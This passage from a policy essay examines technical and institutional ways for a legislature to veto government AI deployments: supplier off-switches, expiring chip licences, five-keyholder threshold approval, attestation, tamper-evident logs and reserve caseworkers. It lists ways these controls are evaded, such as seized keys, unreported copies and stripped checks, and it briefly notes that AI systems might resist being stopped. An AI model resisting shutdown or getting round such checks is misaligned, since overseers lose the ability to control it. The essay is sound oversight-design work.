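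The proposal would allow sensitive uses, such as choosing targets or profiling people, only where the supplier can still switch the model off. The model would run in the supplier's cloud, or on the customer's premises with a permanent connection that lets the supplier monitor and suspend it. On isolated networks, where the supplier can do neither, customers would get limited models for jobs like translation and predicting when equipment needs maintenance. The supplier would try to remove these models' other abilities so thoroughly that restoring them would not be worthwhile. Licences for the limited models would expire after 12 months.

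This is a sensible response to the problem that a supplier can't recall software from a network it can't reach. But under the framework, the supplier need only be able to suspend a service within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect a violation, which could be far too late in a war as fast as the one with Iran. The framework would also let the supplier restrict particular functions while it investigates, since a sudden stop might endanger soldiers.

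A review body of seven senior staff would examine sensitive contracts before the company signed them, normally within ten working days, but could not block them. If it did not respond in time, the contract could go ahead. If it objected, the chief scientist or chief executive could still proceed after giving written reasons. An annual report would tell the company's AI staff how often they had done so. Employees who learned that leaders had overridden an objection to their project could decline to keep working on it.

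Nobody could remove the monitoring or suspension tools from a sensitive deployment without the body's approval, but otherwise it would only give advice. Turner deliberately made it advisory, and expected the company's cloud business to push deals through any loophole. Publicity inside the company might restrain executives who need to keep scarce researchers, but it would do little if most of those researchers supported the contract.

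Even a review body with a full veto would be exercising the supplier's power to refuse, which has the same weaknesses as Anthropic's refusal. The rules on hosting are more useful to a legislature, which could require that the most dangerous functions run only where an outside body can suspend them, whichever company wins the contract.

### Licences that lapse

A suspension switch works only if someone uses it. An expiring licence works more like a prior-approval rule, because the system stops unless someone renews its permission.

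*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build this into an AI chip. The licensing office signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip contains a matching public key to check the signature. The licence specifies the chip and how much work it may do. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the office issues another licence. Each new licence carries a higher number, so the chip can recognise and reject old ones. Ansari describes one proposal in which an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal speed.

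The chip doesn't need an internet connection to receive its licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that someone could deliver the licence on physical media, so the method could work on the isolated networks where no host can suspend anything.

The length of the licence determines how quickly a veto takes effect. If parliament refuses a system two days into a 30-day licence, the system can run for another 28 days. An hourly licence would stop it within an hour, but a brief power cut at the licensing office could then also shut the system down.

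Chip licences are also imprecise. A chip can count its calculations without detecting whether they are used to score benefit claims or forecast floods, so refusing a licence would stop both if they shared the same hardware. A licence check inside the benefits software would be more precise, but whoever controls that software could remove the check more easily.

The licensing office has to be outside the agency, and the agency must not be able to get the office's signing key. A government could still seize the key, stockpile licences before an expected refusal, tamper with the chips or use chips that need no licence. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish owners who would make little effort to cheat, owners who would spend heavily but want to avoid being caught, and owners who don't care whether they are caught. A government that openly defied its legislature would be in the last group, which is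 the hardest to stop.

Many chips will also need no licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects existing chips to remain in use for a substantial period even if every new one has built-in controls. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed a faster route, an update to firmware, the basic software that operates a device. It estimated that chips with certain common security features could support licensing within a year. This licensing would be harder to defeat on thousands of chips than on one, but a government agency might need only a few.

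### Five keyholders

If one official issues the licences, the government has to bribe, frighten or replace only that person. Threshold authorisation divides this power among several keyholders, and a set number of them must agree before the system may run.

One way to do this is to split a secret key, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The secret is a number, represented by the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis. Each of five people gets one other point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the secret, while two points fit parabolas that cross the axis at any height, so two people learn nothing. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.) But whoever combines the three points then has the entire key and can use it again. Repeated approvals are safer if each keyholder signs every licence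 separately and the hardware counts the signatures.

Suppose a country gives the five keys to the speaker of parliament, the leader of the opposition, a senior judge, the auditor general and the ombudsman. The system needs a new licence every week, and each keyholder is reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others.

| Approvals needed | Refusals that block the system | Chance that enough keyholders are reachable | Accidental stops |
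|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | Three | 99.9% | About one in 17 years |
| Four of five | Two | 97.7% | About one a year |
| Five of five | One | 77.4% | About 12 a year |

The figure for four of five is the probability that all five are reachable (0.95⁵, or 77.38%) plus the probability that exactly one is not (5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or 20.36%).

The easier it is to veto the system, the more often it stops by accident. No government would accept a benefits service that failed 12 times a year because a keyholder was unavailable. But many of these failures happen because keyholders are asked to sign on a single day. If they had three days to sign before the old licence expired, and their absences on different days were unrelated, the licence would be renewed about 99.9% of the time even if all five had to sign. Real absences often last longer than three days, so each keyholder would need a deputy.

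More time doesn't prevent obstruction. If all five keys were required, one keyholder could hold up everyone's housing benefit to win a concession on something else. If only three were required, a government whose allies held three keys would face no veto. If the opposition held the other two, a four-of-five rule would let those two keyholders block the system together, but neither could block it alone. Four of five therefore seems reasonable for a dangerous surveillance system, and three of five for a service that people depend on every day.

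Keyholders can also all become unreachable at once. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system, protects a master key by requiring at least three of seven keyholders to attend a ceremony. When the pandemic stopped travel in April 2020, keyholders mailed their keys to ICANN's staff, who produced nine months of signatures in one session instead of the usual three months' worth. That was a sensible way to keep the internet running, but keyholders who give their keys to an agency's staff no longer have a veto over the agency.

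A government could also replace or threaten the keyholders, or remove the signature check from machines it controls. Most existing proposals are instead for several governments to jointly approve the training of a powerful model. Ansari, who compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, found no prototype. One open question is what should happen when a keyholder doesn't respond.

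### Proof of which software ran

A keyholder who approves a system needs to know that the agency is running that system and not a modified one. In remote attestation, the hardware produces a signed report of the software it has loaded. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes three roles: the machine that reports, the verifier that checks the report, and the party that relies on the result.

The verifier sends the machine a random number. The machine's security hardware calculates a hash of its software, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. The hardware signs the hash together with the random number, so the agency can't reuse an old report. The verifier then compares the hash with that of the approved version. The two would differ if the agency had quietly changed a fraud system to flag more people, but they would also differ if it had only corrected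 a spelling mistake, so someone still has to decide which changes need a new vote.

A tamper-evident log uses hashes to make changes to the record of what a system did detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the hashes no longer match from that point on. An outside body must keep a recent hash, or the agency could rewrite the entire log without detection. The log also can't show a search that the system never recorded.

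The verifier and whoever keeps the hashes must be independent of the agency. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) acknowledges that attestation still requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer and the verifier. Intel's secure enclaves, an earlier technology for protecting software from the computer's owner, turned out to have a series of weaknesses.

An agency could avoid these controls by running another copy on a machine that sends no reports. Attestation can confirm that one computer is running the approved version, but it can't detect what is running on unreported machines. It also can't stop a system from running, so it would be more effective if the licensing office renewed a licence only after receiving a matching report and an unbroken log.

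### Keeping the release keys at home

*Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis*, a user's post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, combines several of these ideas. It proposes that a model could run on foreign computers while a gate in Europe holds the keys and checks each output. The gate would release an output only if the request was authorised, its purpose and destination were permitted, and the model had behaved in an approved way. The post calls this an absolute "Veto Power" over every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step.

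A European benefits ministry that uses an American model could set up its payment system to reject any decision that lacks a domestic signature. A regulator could then stop decisions from taking effect by withholding the signing key. Engineers could build this much with ordinary digital signatures.

The rest of the proposal is weaker. No person could read every token, so software would apply rules people wrote in advance, and the veto would be only as good as those rules. Checking that a model "behaved in an approved way" is an unsolved problem for large language models, and the post includes no test results. It criticises output filters for acting after a model has generated something dangerous, but its own gate acts at the same point. By then the foreign host may have seen both the claimant's data and the answer.

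It also doesn't specify which domestic body holds the keys, so the system's operator could hold them. Giving them to the ministry would increase Europe's control over the supplier but not its citizens' control over the ministry. Domestic keys also can't keep the service running if the foreign host stops it.

### How mature the hardware is

Ansari's ratings from April 2026 are a rough guide to what a legislature could require now.

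| Control | Rating | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension by a cloud host | Currently deployable | Companies already use it |
| Attestation using commercial security hardware | Near-term | It needs engineering but no basic research |
| Attestation that could resist a state | Requires research and development | It is plausible but has no working prototype |
| Chip licences and off-switches | Requires research and development | They are plausible but have no working prototype |
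| Approval by several keyholders, built into hardware | Speculative | It is a concept without a clear way to build it |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. A legislature that wanted chip licences might therefore have to wait until the early 2030s. Software versions of licences, logs and shared approval could be ready much sooner, and would probably be good enough to catch careless agencies and those that fear exposure.

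Ansari argues that hardware controls should aim to reveal tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because making them impossible to defeat is unrealistic. That is a sensible aim for controls that enforce a veto too, as long as someone checks for tampering and can punish whoever did it.

### Copies and foreign switches

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in a file, and a state that has the file can run the model on any suitable computer. Suspending the original service then achieves little, and chip licences help only if the state has no unlicensed chips. A legislature has its best chance before the supplier delivers the weights, when it can insist on outside hosting. The military has good reasons to object, since an enemy could cut the connection to an outside host or use it to break in. (Some researchers also worry that AI systems might themselves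 resist being stopped, which is another reason to keep the controls where the system can't change them.)

In most countries, outside hosting for the most capable models would mean relying on a foreign company. Ansari thinks many states would find a remote off-switch unacceptable because it would give whoever held it leverage. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but several European governments took the episode as a warning.

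A domestic host avoids that danger, but the country's own government can coerce it more easily because its police can enter the building. A foreign host is harder to coerce but may obey another government. A country could split control by keeping the computers at home and giving some of the keys to trusted institutions abroad. Those institutions could then refuse to renew a licence, though a government that already had the weights might be able to keep running the model anyway. Few parliaments would be comfortable giving foreigners even that much power over a police or welfare system.

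### When nobody is left to do the work

A veto can also fail because using it would hurt too many people. The housing-benefit ministry with 400,000 claims a year would need about 227 caseworkers to replace its AI. If the ministry has dismissed all its caseworkers, about 7,700 undecided claims will pile up every week after the system stops. Keyholders who know this will keep signing, even if they think the system is unfair.

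The harm from stopping a system depends on what the system does. A ministry can switch off fraud-detection software and keep paying people, though some fraud will go undetected. Software that decides new claims is harder to do without, because tenants waiting for their first payment may be evicted.

The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider requiring companies to be able to switch a service to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. Returning to an earlier version is a quick, cheap fix for a bad update, but it doesn't help if parliament has decided that no AI should do the job.

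The ministry needs trained caseworkers in reserve to do that. With 60 of them, it could handle about a quarter of its claims, starting with tenants who face eviction. These caseworkers would have to decide real claims regularly, because the rules change and people forget rules they don't use. The reserve would cost money every year and might never be needed, so a finance ministry would be tempted to cut it. A legislature could prevent this by making the reserve a condition of approval, and by requiring the ministry to switch the AI off for one ordinary week each year and publish how many claimants were paid late.
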